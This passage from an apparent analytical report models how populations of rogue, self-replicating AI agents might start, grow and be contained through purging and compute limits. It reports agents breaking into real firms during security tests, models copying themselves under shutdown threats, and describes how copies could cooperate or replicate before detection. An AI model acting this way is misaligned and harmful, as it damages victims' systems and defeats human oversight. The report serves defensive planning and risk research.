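AISI's frequency is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The frequency also varied greatly by model. Nine of the ten runs AISI counted used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%). The tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

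Anthropic's own rate changes just as much with the choice of runs. Its first review found one incident per 47,000 runs. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found four incidents in total, or about one in 120 million. The rate was about 2,500 times lower, presumably because most of the added transcripts gave Claude much less opportunity to do harm. A chance per run is only useful for predicting c if the runs it comes from resemble the runs one is worried about.

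The eight incidents at Anthropic (four), Meta (one) and Google (three) also shared a cause. Irregular attributed the Meta and Google cases to the same problem in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, so the eight incidents are closer to one event than to eight. A shared cause could also make new rogue lineages start in bursts. An average of one start a month might mean 120 starts once a decade, after a single widespread mistake. With b = 0.25 and r = 0.20, the chance of a lasting lineage starting in a given year would then be about 10% instead of 91%, but a burst would almost certainly produce at least one.

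Public counts probably miss many cases. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about its three cases at the end of July, but Google disclosed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that the hacks had caused no harm. Victims may not notice break-ins either. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not detected theirs. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Almost all of these posts were open for anyone to read, but nobody publicised them until outside researchers did.

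### Why none of this measures c

No incident in the table produced a self-sustaining lineage, or even one known rogue copy. In the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape, and the agents at AISI did not try to break out of their test environment. A break-in starts a new lineage only if the agent also gets a model running somewhere its operator does not control, with software that lets it keep operating.

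One could try to estimate c by multiplying the number of runs, the chance of a break-in and the chance that a break-in leaves a rogue copy behind. The last factor is hard to estimate. None of Anthropic's six runs left a copy, but even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with any chance up to 39%.

The absence of starts puts a ceiling on c. If none of n independent runs produced a start, the chance per run is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 141,006 runs, the ceiling is one in 47,000, so a million such runs a day could produce anywhere from zero to 21 starts a day. If all 481 million transcripts were free of starts too, the ceiling falls to one in 160 million, or one start every 160 days at the same volume. However, this lower ceiling applies to an ordinary mix of work, and c may depend mostly on a small number of risky runs. Anthropic also used Claude for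 the second stage of the larger scan, which is a weakness if the concern is a model that hides what it is doing.

Another approach is to ask whether an agent could start a lineage if it tried. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes METR's 2026 research with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Studies like this can show that an agent could start a lineage, but not how often that would happen.

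### Deliberate release

The rate of deliberate releases depends on how many people have a capable open-weight model and the skill to set it loose, not on the number of runs at AI companies. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or monitor what happens to it. The agent's own inclinations also matter less, because a person can instruct it to spread. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when researchers told them, for example, to avoid being killed.

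Suppose 10,000 people could release a working agent and one in 1,000 of them does so each year. That makes ten releases a year, compared with twelve accidental starts in the earlier example. But a person can start several copies at once. With b = 0.25 and r = 0.20, a release of ten independent copies has an 89% chance of lasting (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a single copy. Ten such releases would leave about nine lasting populations a year, while twelve accidental starts of one copy each would leave between two and three. A person can also learn from a failed release and try again with a better agent, so anyone judging the next release by past failures would underestimate the danger.

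Better security inside AI companies reduces this source of c only by preventing the theft of models that are not yet public. Testing before publication might help, but The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that the US government told developers in August 2026 that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. Limits on compute would prevent some releases by people who need to rent a server. If the first copy runs on a home computer, the limits could only slow its descendants.

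Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate release that led to a self-sustaining population, so the chance per person is as uncertain as the chance per run. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and people have been releasing self-replicating programs for decades. But the motives for releasing old computer worms may not carry over to AI agents. Someone who wants ransom money has good reason to keep control of an agent, because one that earns and spends for itself is of little use to them. This should make release rarer than the number of capable people suggests, but one vandal who doesn't care about the money would be enough to start a lineage.

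## When copies cooperate or react to removal

If a vandal releases three copies of an agent, they may all fail, but a thousand copies might succeed by working together. The growth equation used so far leaves this out because it gives each copy the same chance of success no matter how many others are running. It also assumes that copies don't replicate faster when defenders start removing them. If either assumption is wrong, some parameters matter much more than the equation suggests.

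### Growth that needs a crowd

Crawley and Tanaka also model agents that cooperate. In this version, all N copies join in one shared attempt during each interval τ, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κN copies on average, as if one break-in let every member of the group start new copies. The loss is still μN, so

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

As before, the population grows if the chance of success is above μ/κ, but that chance now depends on the size of the population.

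To work out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by the same factor. They assume that each extra step also solves the same fraction of the cases that were still failing. If copies explore different branches and share what they find, twice as many copies do twice as much useful work. Together, these assumptions give

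p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that testers measured with a group of N_ref copies, and β (beta) is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). With β = 0.035, doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, so a group that succeeds 10% of the time with 16 copies succeeds about 12% of the time with 32.

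Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population smaller than this shrinks, and a larger one grows. (Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, N_ref = 16, p_ref = 0.10, μ/κ = 0.20 and β = 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, and raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 29. N_crit is therefore about 463 copies. If attempts take a day and κ = 1, a group of 16 shrinks by 10% a day, while a group of 10,000 grows by about 8% a day. A tester who tried 16 agents would correctly conclude that they could not sustain themselves, but would have no warning that 500 could.

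### A threshold that moves easily

Because β is so small, the exponent 1/β is large (about 29 in the example), and it magnifies small changes in the other inputs. The figures below show the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| μ/κ rises from 0.20 to 0.25 | 2,930 |
| μ/κ falls from 0.20 to 0.15 | 82 |
| Success of 16 copies rises from 10% to 15% | 90 |
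| β falls from 0.035 to 0.025 | 1,780 |
| β rises from 0.035 to 0.069 | 88 |

With κ = 1 and one-day attempts, μ/κ equals the removal rate r. Raising r by a quarter makes the critical size more than six times larger, so a modest improvement in purging could help a great deal here, and a modest decline would do just as much harm.

The two values of β in the table are the ends of the range that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with 1, 4 and 16 agents at each of five levels of reasoning effort, so each fit rests on three data points. OpenAI gave neither the number of trials nor the margins of error. Many other curves would pass near the same points but differ widely at 500 agents. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the fitted β was much higher,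 between 0.113 and 0.328. With those values, the critical size in the example would be only 23 to 45.

Neither benchmark measures replication, and nobody has measured how much extra agents help with moving and starting a model, the steps where Palisade's agents mostly failed. Crawley and Tanaka offer the fits only to check that their formula is not absurd, and that limited use seems right. The critical size for current models could be thirty or thirty thousand, or there could be no critical size.

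There would be none if cooperation stopped paying off soon enough. Crawley and Tanaka try three less favourable assumptions, keeping the other numbers in the example:

- If doubling the group adds less than double the useful work, because agents repeat each other's searches, the critical size rises to about 1,714. (A β fitted to measured success rates already includes this loss, so nobody should subtract it twice.)
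- If a shared channel or coordinator limits the group's total work, the critical size is about 550. But no population of any size grows if β is below about 0.026, and the bottom of the SEC-Bench Pro range is 0.025.
- If very large groups get in each other's way, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 copies. It would then level off at 2,610, and a purge that left more than 761 would let it grow back.

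The congestion case seems the least likely, since copies that got in each other's way could split into separate groups.

The assumption that a success adds κN copies matters more than any of these. It is plausible if a stolen password opens a large cloud account, but much less plausible if each break-in yields one server. Suppose each success made room for at most 50 new copies, the copies together made one attempt a day, and a fifth of them disappeared daily. Losses would then exceed gains whenever there were more than 250 copies, however well they worked together.

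### What a critical size means for purging and limits

If a critical size N_crit exists, purging only has to bring the population below it, rather than find nearly every copy. Ordinary removal is then enough to eliminate the rest.

The decline may be slow, though. Suppose the 1,000 copies in the example are growing at about 2% a day, and a single large purge cuts them to 400. Because this is only just below the threshold of 463, the population takes about 110 days to fall to 16. If the purge leaves 100 copies, it takes 27 days. These figures, like the others below, are illustrative and assume κ = 1 and one-day attempts. A team that stopped routine removal after its initial success would lower r, and N_crit could fall below the number of copies left.

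When copies cooperate, a limit on compute can also prevent takeoff, whereas with independent copies a smaller reachable pool K only lowers the level at which a growing population settles. A pool of 400 machines keeps the population below the critical size of 463, so it cannot sustain itself. A pool of 2,000 is too large to do this at r = 0.20, but small enough at r = 0.25, where the critical size is 2,930. Spending on purging can therefore make an otherwise inadequate compute limit sufficient.

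Defenders could also stop the copies from cooperating. If they split 1,000 copies into ten groups of 100 that cannot communicate with each other, each group shrinks by about 4% a day, even if defenders shut none down. OpenAI's responders did something similar in July 2026 by disabling the agents' shared file repositories. Copies on the open internet would have many more ways to reconnect.

Cooperation also creates a threshold in the creation rate c. If every new copy finds the existing group and joins it, the example population settles at about 77 with four new copies a day, but never settles with five. Instead it grows slowly, taking more than two years to pass 463, after which it would keep growing even if new copies stopped arriving. If the copies were independent, the same increase in c would raise the settled population by only a quarter.

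The number of copies that escape together may matter more than how often escapes happen. A lone escaped agent would be far below the critical size, but companies already run agents in large groups. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, though its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. If a large group escaped together, it could be above the critical size from the first day, and the response delay L would then do as much harm as it does with fast independent copies.

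### Whether threats make agents replicate

Purging would be less effective if copies reacted to it by replicating more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a reaction in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They gave agents ordinary maintenance work on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines whose shared software starts and stops copies of programs), with instructions that never mentioned replication. Each agent ran a service that had become overloaded, and starting more copies of itself was the obvious remedy.

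The researchers then made the task harder for four models. In one version, they told the agent not to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. In another, they also told it that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. Each model had ten trials in each version.

| Model | Replicated, no ban | Replicated, ban | Replicated, ban and shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
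| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise o4-mini, which replicated more often under the shutdown threat and made more copies than the task needed in two trials, up from none. But the rise in replication from 20% to 30% is a difference of one trial, which could easily be chance. The ban had a much clearer effect on two of the models. They also say the Claude models stopped all replication under the ban, but their results show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial, though it never made more copies than the task required.

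In a second experiment, an automated process kept shutting down instances of a service that the agent had been told to keep available. The researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate deployment that the process was not shutting down. They compared 21 models on this task and the original overload task, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models.

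| Model | Made too many copies, overload | Made too many copies, termination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |

The large jump in the Claude models was not the general pattern. Under a threat of termination, the share of trials with too many copies rose for seven of the 21 models and fell for ten. The share with any replication rose for three and fell for twelve.

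It is also hard to tell self-preservation from obedience here, because someone had asked the agent to keep a service running, which normally means replacing lost instances. The agents had permission to control the cluster, so they did not have to break into anything or pay for compute. These experiments are evidence about what authorised agents choose to do under pressure, which is relevant to c, but they do not estimate how much a rogue copy's replication rate b would rise during a purge.

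Related work from the same laboratory leaves it unclear whether reasoning makes models more prone to over-replicate. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the overload task and placed most models in its green zone for self-replication, where routine monitoring is enough. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards, and none reached the red zone. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen models were more restrained on this task with reasoning. Qwen3-8B made too many copies in five of ten trials with reasoning and seven of ten without. For the larger Qwen3-32B under termination, their tables give conflicting results on which version did worse.

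Most of these models are also old by late 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the laboratory's assessment with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adds a self-replication scenario with persistent termination threats. However, the test still measures behaviour in a managed cluster.

Even a fairly weak reaction to purging could matter a lot. Suppose each removal leads the surviving copies to make s extra copies, on top of their usual replication rate b. The effective removal rate then falls from r to r(1 − s), as it does when removed copies start running again. With b = 0.10, removal has to exceed 20% a day if s = 0.5, and 50% if s = 0.8. If every removal led to one or more extra copies, purging could never shrink the population. But copies can only react this way if they were previously replicating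 more slowly than they could. A population that already replicates as fast as its skills, money and available machines allow can't speed up, so preemptive limits that keep copies short of compute would also make purging more reliable.

### Safe separately, dangerous together

Even if investigators measure each kind of copy correctly, they can go wrong by adding up the results. Besides the source–sink model, Cadotte gives an example with two lineages that help each other. One might supply stolen credentials and the other computing capacity. Alone, each lineage shrinks by 25% a generation. With x copies of its partner present, its size is instead multiplied each generation by

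0.75 + 0.75x/(100 + x)

Cadotte uses arbitrary units, and one unit here stands for 100 copies. A lineage grows when its partner has more than 50 copies. Two lineages of 100 copies each therefore grow from 200 copies in total to about 450 after five generations, 1,900 after ten and 12,800 after fifteen. Either lineage alone would shrink to one or two copies in fifteen generations.

This is another critical size, and it gives defenders the same advantage. If they reduce both lineages to 25 copies or fewer, the lineages shrink by at least 10% a generation. Defenders can also concentrate on purging whichever lineage is easier to find. Eliminating the credential thieves, for example, would leave the other lineage shrinking by 25% a generation. An investigator who tested each lineage separately would see no need for either measure.

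The timing of lapses in enforcement also matters. In a variant with a weaker partnership, Cadotte lets random events double or halve both lineages in each generation, with equal probability. Two good generations in a row take each lineage from 100 copies to more than 300. This happens half the time if the first generation's luck always persists, but cannot happen within two generations if good and bad generations always alternate. Good generations are equally common on average in both cases. Two consecutive lapses may thus be much worse for a purging team than two separate ones.

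Cadotte's last example uses abstract rules, which can be illustrated by defenders who switch between two controls. In some generations they clear out stolen machines, while each copy on a rented server leaves two successors on stolen machines. In other generations they close the rented accounts, while each copy on a stolen machine leaves two successors on rented servers. Applying either control twice in a row wipes out the population, because the second round removes the successors left during the first.

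Alternating the two controls every generation can fail completely. Ten copies on rented servers become 20 on stolen machines, then 40 on rented servers, and after ten generations there are 10,240. This growth requires the copies to start in the right place, but alternating can also fail without such a strict pattern. In another of Cadotte's cases, both kinds of copy leave some successors of each kind. Either control alone cuts the population by about 45% a generation in the long run, while alternating them doubles it.

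Keeping each control in place for at least two generations solves the problem in that case. The population may rise briefly after a switch, but it then shrinks by about a fifth or more per generation on average. The number of days this requires depends on how fast copies replicate. Switching every week would be safe if a generation lasted a day or two, but not if it lasted a week. In the example with stolen machines and rented accounts, if defenders could run both controls at once, the copies would have no uncontrolled place to move to.

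## Which parameters change the choice

Running both controls costs more than running one, so a defender with a limited budget still has to decide which to strengthen first. The parameter with the largest effect on the rogue population may not help with that decision, because a parameter can greatly change the number of copies without changing which response is better. For example, if removal is faster than replication and new lineages become ten times as common, there will be ten times as many copies under either response, and the same response will still leave fewer.

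*The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper on how to test models, distinguishes the purpose of finding the parameters that control a system from that of comparing outcomes under different decisions.

### How strongly each parameter moves the population

An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when one parameter rises by 1%. Below the growth threshold, the population settles at c/(r − b), where c is the creation rate, r is the removal rate, and b is the replication rate. Differentiating this gives elasticities of 1 for c, −r/(r − b) for r, and b/(r − b) for b.

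Above the threshold, suppose a fixed number of founders start together and no new lineages arrive. After T days, the population is the number of founders times e^((b − r)T). The population's elasticity is 1 with respect to the number of founders, −rT with respect to the removal rate and bT with respect to the replication rate. All three rows below use b = 0.10 per day.

| Situation | New lineages or founders | Removal rate r | Replication rate b |
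|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.20, settled population | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| r = 0.11, settled population | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| r = 0.05, after 100 days | 1 | −5 | 10 |

Near the threshold, a 1% rise in the removal rate cuts the population by about 11%, while a 1% fall in the creation rate still cuts it by only 1%. Attempt success q and yield κ have the same elasticity as b, because b = κq/τ. Replication time τ has an elasticity of the same size but opposite sign, provided that copies face a fixed daily risk of removal. Above the threshold, the effects of b and r keep growing with time, and after 200 days they are twice as large as in the table.

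These figures hold only for small changes. At r = 0.11, a 10% rise in r cuts the population by 52%, not the 110% that the elasticity implies, and a 10% fall takes r below b, so there is no settled population. *A Transmission Model for the Ecology of an Avian Blood Parasite*, which uses both elasticities and a broader method, warns that elasticities explore only a small region and require some confidence in the values held fixed, which nobody has for rogue copies.

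### Equal percentages and equal amounts

The removal rate r has the larger elasticity when it exceeds the replication rate b, and b has the larger one when it exceeds r. Equal percentage changes therefore favour purging below the threshold and limits above it. This is mostly because 1% of a larger number is a larger change. Adding 0.01 to r does as much as taking 0.01 off b, so to choose between them, a defender needs to know how much money or effort each change takes and how far it can go.

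Suppose b = 0.10 and r = 0.05. (All worked figures in this section are illustrative.) Each 0.01 added to r costs $300,000 a year in investigators, and each 0.01 taken off b costs $200,000 in customer checks. Limits are cheaper, but if 70% of new copies start on stolen machines, the checks can take at most 0.03 off b, and the population still grows with limits alone. The cheapest way to reach the threshold is then to take 0.03 off b with limits and add 0.02 to r with purging, which costs $1.2 million, compared with $1.5 million for purging alone.

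Whether the replication rate b affects the choice depends on how the limits work. If limits always lower b by 0.03 and a larger purging team always raises r by 0.05, purging does more whatever the values of b and r. If limits instead block 30% of new copies, they lower the replication rate by 0.3b. This is more than 0.05 when b is above about 0.17, so limits are the better choice when replication is faster than that.

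### When limits are worth their yearly cost

Biologists who study invasive species also weigh the yearly cost of prevention against the cost of dealing with an outbreak. *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (Leung, Lodge and colleagues, 2002) compares keeping zebra mussels out of a lake with controlling them after they arrive. (Zebra mussels are small shellfish that clog power plants' water pipes.) Prevention is worth paying for if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces the probability of an invasion, multiplied by the difference in value between an uninvaded lake and a newly invaded one. Both values assume the best available management from then on.

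For rogue copies, the rule becomes

E × (H_P − H_L) > C

E is the expected number of outbreaks a year, which is smaller than 365c if many lineages die out before doing any harm. H_P is the average harm and clean-up cost of an outbreak when defenders rely on purging. H_L is the average for the same outbreaks with limits in force, counting any that the limits would have prevented as zero. C is the yearly cost of the limits, including the burden on honest customers.

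In Leung and colleagues' data, 44% of 95 at-risk lakes in Michigan were invaded within seven years, a risk of about 0.7% a month. They calculated that cutting this risk by a tenth would be worth at most $324,000 a year for one lake with a power plant. By comparison, the US Fish and Wildlife Service distributed $825,000 in 2001 to manage all aquatic invaders in all the country's lakes. However, nobody had measured what any prevention method cost or achieved.

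The planning period also affected the answer. In a hypothetical lake, prevention was a good investment over 25 years, but over five years the best policy was to spend nothing on either prevention or control. Officials who expect to be in office for only a few years may undervalue limits on AI agents' resources for the same reason.

Two differences make the mussels an imperfect guide. First, no one could remove an established population from a whole lake, so an invaded lake's losses continued, which made prevention more valuable. A rogue outbreak that a purge can end causes much smaller losses, although one that survives on machines the purge can't reach would be more like the mussels. Second, the 0.7% figure came from observing 95 lakes, and nobody has a comparable record of how often rogue lineages start.

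*Invasive Insect Species* reports that economic studies generally find preventing or containing an invasion more cost-effective than repairing the damage later. This is better evidence for acting early than for choosing either limits or purges. It is sometimes a reason to prefer limits, but containment also includes finding the first few invaders quickly, as an early purge does.

### A worked example

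Suppose an outbreak starts with one copy, b is 0.25 per day, and no copies disappear until purging begins on day 20. The removal rate then becomes 0.35. The total running time, in copy-days, is

(e^(bL) − 1)/b + e^(bL)/(r − b)

where L is the response delay. This comes to about 2,070 copy-days. At $1,000 of harm and clean-up per copy-day, the outbreak costs about $2.1 million.

Limits that cut b by 20% would reduce the total to about 630 copy-days, saving $1.44 million per outbreak. If the limits cost $2 million a year, they pay for themselves when there are more than 1.4 outbreaks a year. Spending the $2 million on starting the purge five days sooner would be slightly better, because it would reduce the total to about 590 copy-days.

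The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the number of outbreaks a year above which limits are worth $2 million.

| Change | Copy-days with neither measure | With limits | With purging five days sooner | Outbreaks a year for limits to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,070 | 630 | 590 | 1.4 |
| b falls to 0.20 | 630 | 280 | 230 | 5.6 |
| b rises to 0.30 | 9,400 | 1,600 | 2,100 | 0.26 |
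| r falls to 0.30 | 3,560 | 810 | 1,020 | 0.73 |
| r rises to 0.40 | 1,580 | 540 | 450 | 1.9 |
| L falls to 10 days | 170 | 80 | 45 | 23 |
| L rises to 30 days | 25,300 | 4,700 | 7,200 | 0.10 |
| Limits cut b by only 10% | 2,070 | 1,120 | 590 | 2.1 |
| Limits cut b by 30% | 2,070 | 370 | 590 | 1.2 |

Limits are a better use of the money than starting the purge five days sooner when replication is fast, removal is slow or the delay before purging is long. Limits slow replication on every day of the delay, so they save more when the delay is long, while starting five days sooner always saves five days of growth. Limits also widen the gap between the removal rate r and the replication rate b once purging begins, which matters most when the gap is small.

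The response delay has the largest effect here. With a delay of ten days, limits need 23 outbreaks a year to pay for themselves, but with a delay of 30 days, one outbreak every ten years is enough. (The table does vary L more widely than b or r.)

Because both measures cost the same, doubling the number of outbreaks or the harm per copy-day would double the value of each without changing which is better. The creation rate can decide the choice when the two responses have different fixed costs. Suppose the delay is 30 days and starting sooner costs only $1 million a year. Limits then save about $2.5 million more per outbreak but cost $1 million more a year, so they are better only if outbreaks come more often than about once every two and a half years.

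The example also assumes that each additional copy does the same amount of harm. If a very large outbreak could shut down a power grid, the average would understate the value of whichever response prevents the largest outbreaks. Leung and colleagues note a similar limitation in their work, which assumes that society is neutral about risk. Averages can also hide differences between responses. In the simulations in *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs*, the choice between ways of controlling a disease made a visible difference only in the largest 2.5% of outbreaks that spread to more than one site.

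### Replication before detection

After health authorities contained the 2003 international outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, the epidemiologists Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) studied a closely related problem in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. They asked when authorities can stop an outbreak by isolating people who have symptoms and tracing their contacts.

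Two numbers largely determine whether isolating people with symptoms can control an outbreak. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is how many people an infected person infects on average when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. θ (theta) is the share of those infections passed on by people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. If isolation is perfect and begins as soon as symptoms appear, only those infections still occur, so the outbreak shrinks when R₀θ is below 1, or θ < 1/R₀.

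| Disease | R₀ | θ | Predicted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Isolation with contact tracing works |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | Very difficult, even with both |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | Both would have done little early on |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is harder to control by isolation. A person with HIV (R₀ = 2, θ = 80%) infects 1.6 others before isolation could begin, compared with 0.6 for a person with smallpox (R₀ = 6, θ = 10%).

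For rogue copies, R₀ would be the average number of further copies that one copy makes during its life if nobody hunts for it, and θ would be the share of those it makes before defenders remove it. Limits reduce R₀, and faster purging reduces θ. Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate of b = 0.25 per day, and 5% of copies fail each day on their own. R₀ is then 0.25/0.05, or 5, so purging has to keep θ below 20% for the number of copies to shrink. If defenders remove every copy at the same age, they have to do so within about 4.5 days of its start.

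Limits that halve b also halve R₀, to 2.5. Purging can then succeed with θ as high as 40%, which gives defenders about ten days to purge each copy. A team that needs ten days per copy would barely succeed with the limits and would fail without them. But if that team never finds one in every ten copies, each copy leaves an average of 1.13 others and the population grows again.

Fraser and colleagues assume immediate isolation and count any delay as an increase in θ. Their formula for contact tracing also overestimates the benefit of tracing when isolation is imperfect, because it assumes that missing a person and missing that person's contacts are independent. The same mistake would be easy to make with rogue copies, since investigators who miss a copy also miss the logs that could lead to its descendants. The analogy is weakest where copies can adapt. Unlike a virus, an agent could plan to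 finish replicating before it did anything noticeable, which would raise θ.

Two decades later, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call R₀ and θ a useful rule of thumb but list many other factors that matter, including speed. If two outbreaks have the same R₀ and θ, the faster one is harder to stop because responders have less time.

Thompson and colleagues also point out that "under control" can mean eliminating a disease from an area, preventing its growth or keeping its harm manageable. A network defender who wants no rogue copies at all has to prevent new lineages as well as remove existing ones, whereas preventing growth only requires keeping r above b. A government willing to tolerate some copies might only need to keep the reachable pool small.

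### Three regimes

When removal outpaces replication, the creation rate decides whether limits are worth adding. With b = 0.10 and r = 0.20, the average lineage accumulates ten copy-days and does $10,000 of harm at $1,000 per copy-day. Limits that halve b would save about $3,300 per lineage, so a cost of $2 million would be justified only if about 600 lineages started each year. If only a dozen start each year, the government should rely on purging and make sure it notices them.

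*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* supports the emphasis on detection. In its simulations, authorities usually contained an escaped virus if R₀ was below 1.5, and most failures happened because they didn't detect the outbreak. When they detected it in time, they almost always contained it, typically after three infections.

In this regime the two responses partly duplicate each other. With one new lineage a day, either adding 0.05 to r or subtracting 0.05 from b reduces the settled population from 10 copies to 6.7. Doing both reduces it to 5, so whichever measure is added second removes half as many copies as the first.

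If replication is slightly faster than removal, the choice depends on how high defenders can raise the removal rate r. If purging alone can raise r above the replication rate b, limits are optional. Otherwise, limits must also bring b below r, and the two measures strongly reinforce each other. Suppose b = 0.10 and r = 0.05, purging can add 0.03 to r, and limits can take 0.03 off b. With either measure alone, the population keeps growing by about 2% a day, so evaluators who tested each one separately might reject both. With both measures, r is 0.01 above b, and the population levels off at 100 copies if one new lineage starts each day.

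The size of the reachable pool, K, decides the choice when copies fill the pool before responders act. Starting from one copy, filling it takes roughly ln(K)/(b − r) days, where b is the replication rate and r is the removal rate before purging begins. For a pool of 10,000, that is 37 days if b − r is 0.25 and 184 days if it is 0.05. If the response delay is longer than this, shrinking the pool usually limits the number of copies more than slowing replication does. For stolen computers, shrinking the pool requires patching rather than customer checks.

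A smaller resource pool can also make a purge succeed that would otherwise fail. If a team can remove only a fixed number of copies a day, it removes a smaller fraction of a larger population. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending their model to the opposite case, where large populations lose a bigger fraction of their copies because they are easier to detect.

Suppose the team can remove 50 copies a day, b is 0.10, and replication slows steadily as the pool fills. The population adds the most copies when the pool is half full, at a rate of bK/4 a day. With a pool of 10,000 that is 250 a day, and the team can reduce a full pool only to about 9,500. With any pool smaller than 2,000, the population can never add 50 copies a day, so the same team eventually removes them all. (This ignores new lineages.)

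### Why testing one parameter at a time misleads

A defender who doesn't know b and r precisely may not know which regime applies. Changing one assumption at a time, as in the worked example, is easy to follow but can miss the most dangerous combinations.

Suppose the best estimates are b = 0.10 and r = 0.16, and either could be wrong by up to 0.04. With one new lineage a day, the population settles at about 17 copies. Raising b alone to 0.14 gives 50 copies, and so does lowering r alone to 0.12. If b is 0.14 and r is 0.12, the population grows exponentially, which an analyst who changed only one parameter at a time would miss. If all values within these ranges are equally likely and the errors are independent, the probability of exponential growth is about 3%.

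Changing one parameter at a time explores a smaller share of the parameter space as the number of parameters grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, describe the combinations of three parameters as a cube. Starting from the centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never the corners, where several parameters are extreme together. With ten parameters, it leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. Marino, Hogue and colleagues, in *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology*, make the same criticism of methods that hold all other parameters at their baseline values.

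Global methods vary all the parameters at once. Sobol indices divide the variance of a result among them. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one fixed that parameter at its true value. Its total-order index also includes the variance it causes through interactions with other parameters.

In the example, let the result be 1 if the population grows exponentially and 0 otherwise. The first-order indices of b and r are 14% each. The remaining 72% of the variance comes from their interaction, because growth requires both a high b and a low r. The total-order index of each parameter is therefore 86%. An analyst who looked only at the first-order indices would wrongly conclude that neither parameter matters much.

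Partial rank correlation needs fewer runs of the model. The analyst replaces each value with its rank, removes the linear effects of the other parameters, and measures how closely the result rises or falls with the parameter being tested. The score lies between −1 and 1. Analysts often choose the runs by Latin hypercube sampling. *Modeling the burden of long COVID in California with quality adjusted life-years*, for example, divides each parameter's range into 1,000 intervals and uses each interval once. Ranks suit rogue populations because a few runs that reach a billion copies cannot dominate the score.

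Partial rank correlation can miss a parameter whose effect changes direction. Limits have little benefit when b is low, because there is little to prevent. The benefit is larger when limits can bring b below r, and small again when b is so high that copies fill the pool anyway. The correlation between b and this benefit could therefore be close to zero, even though whether limits are worthwhile depends on b.

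To learn which parameters change the choice, an analyst should calculate the loss under purging and the loss under limits for every sampled combination of parameters, then analyse the difference between the two losses. Analysing the number of copies instead could single out a parameter that doesn't affect the choice. For example, if estimates of c span a factor of 1,000 and estimates of r span a factor of two, c will probably account for most of the variation in the number of copies, even when both responses produce the same loss and c cannot affect which is better.

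The results of all these methods depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. Saltelli and colleagues warn that honest ranges can produce an inconveniently wide spread of results, which tempts modellers to narrow the ranges. If the analyst in the example assumed, without measuring anything, that r could be wrong by only 0.02 instead of 0.04, the 3% chance of exponential growth would fall to zero.

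## Which evaluations are most worth funding

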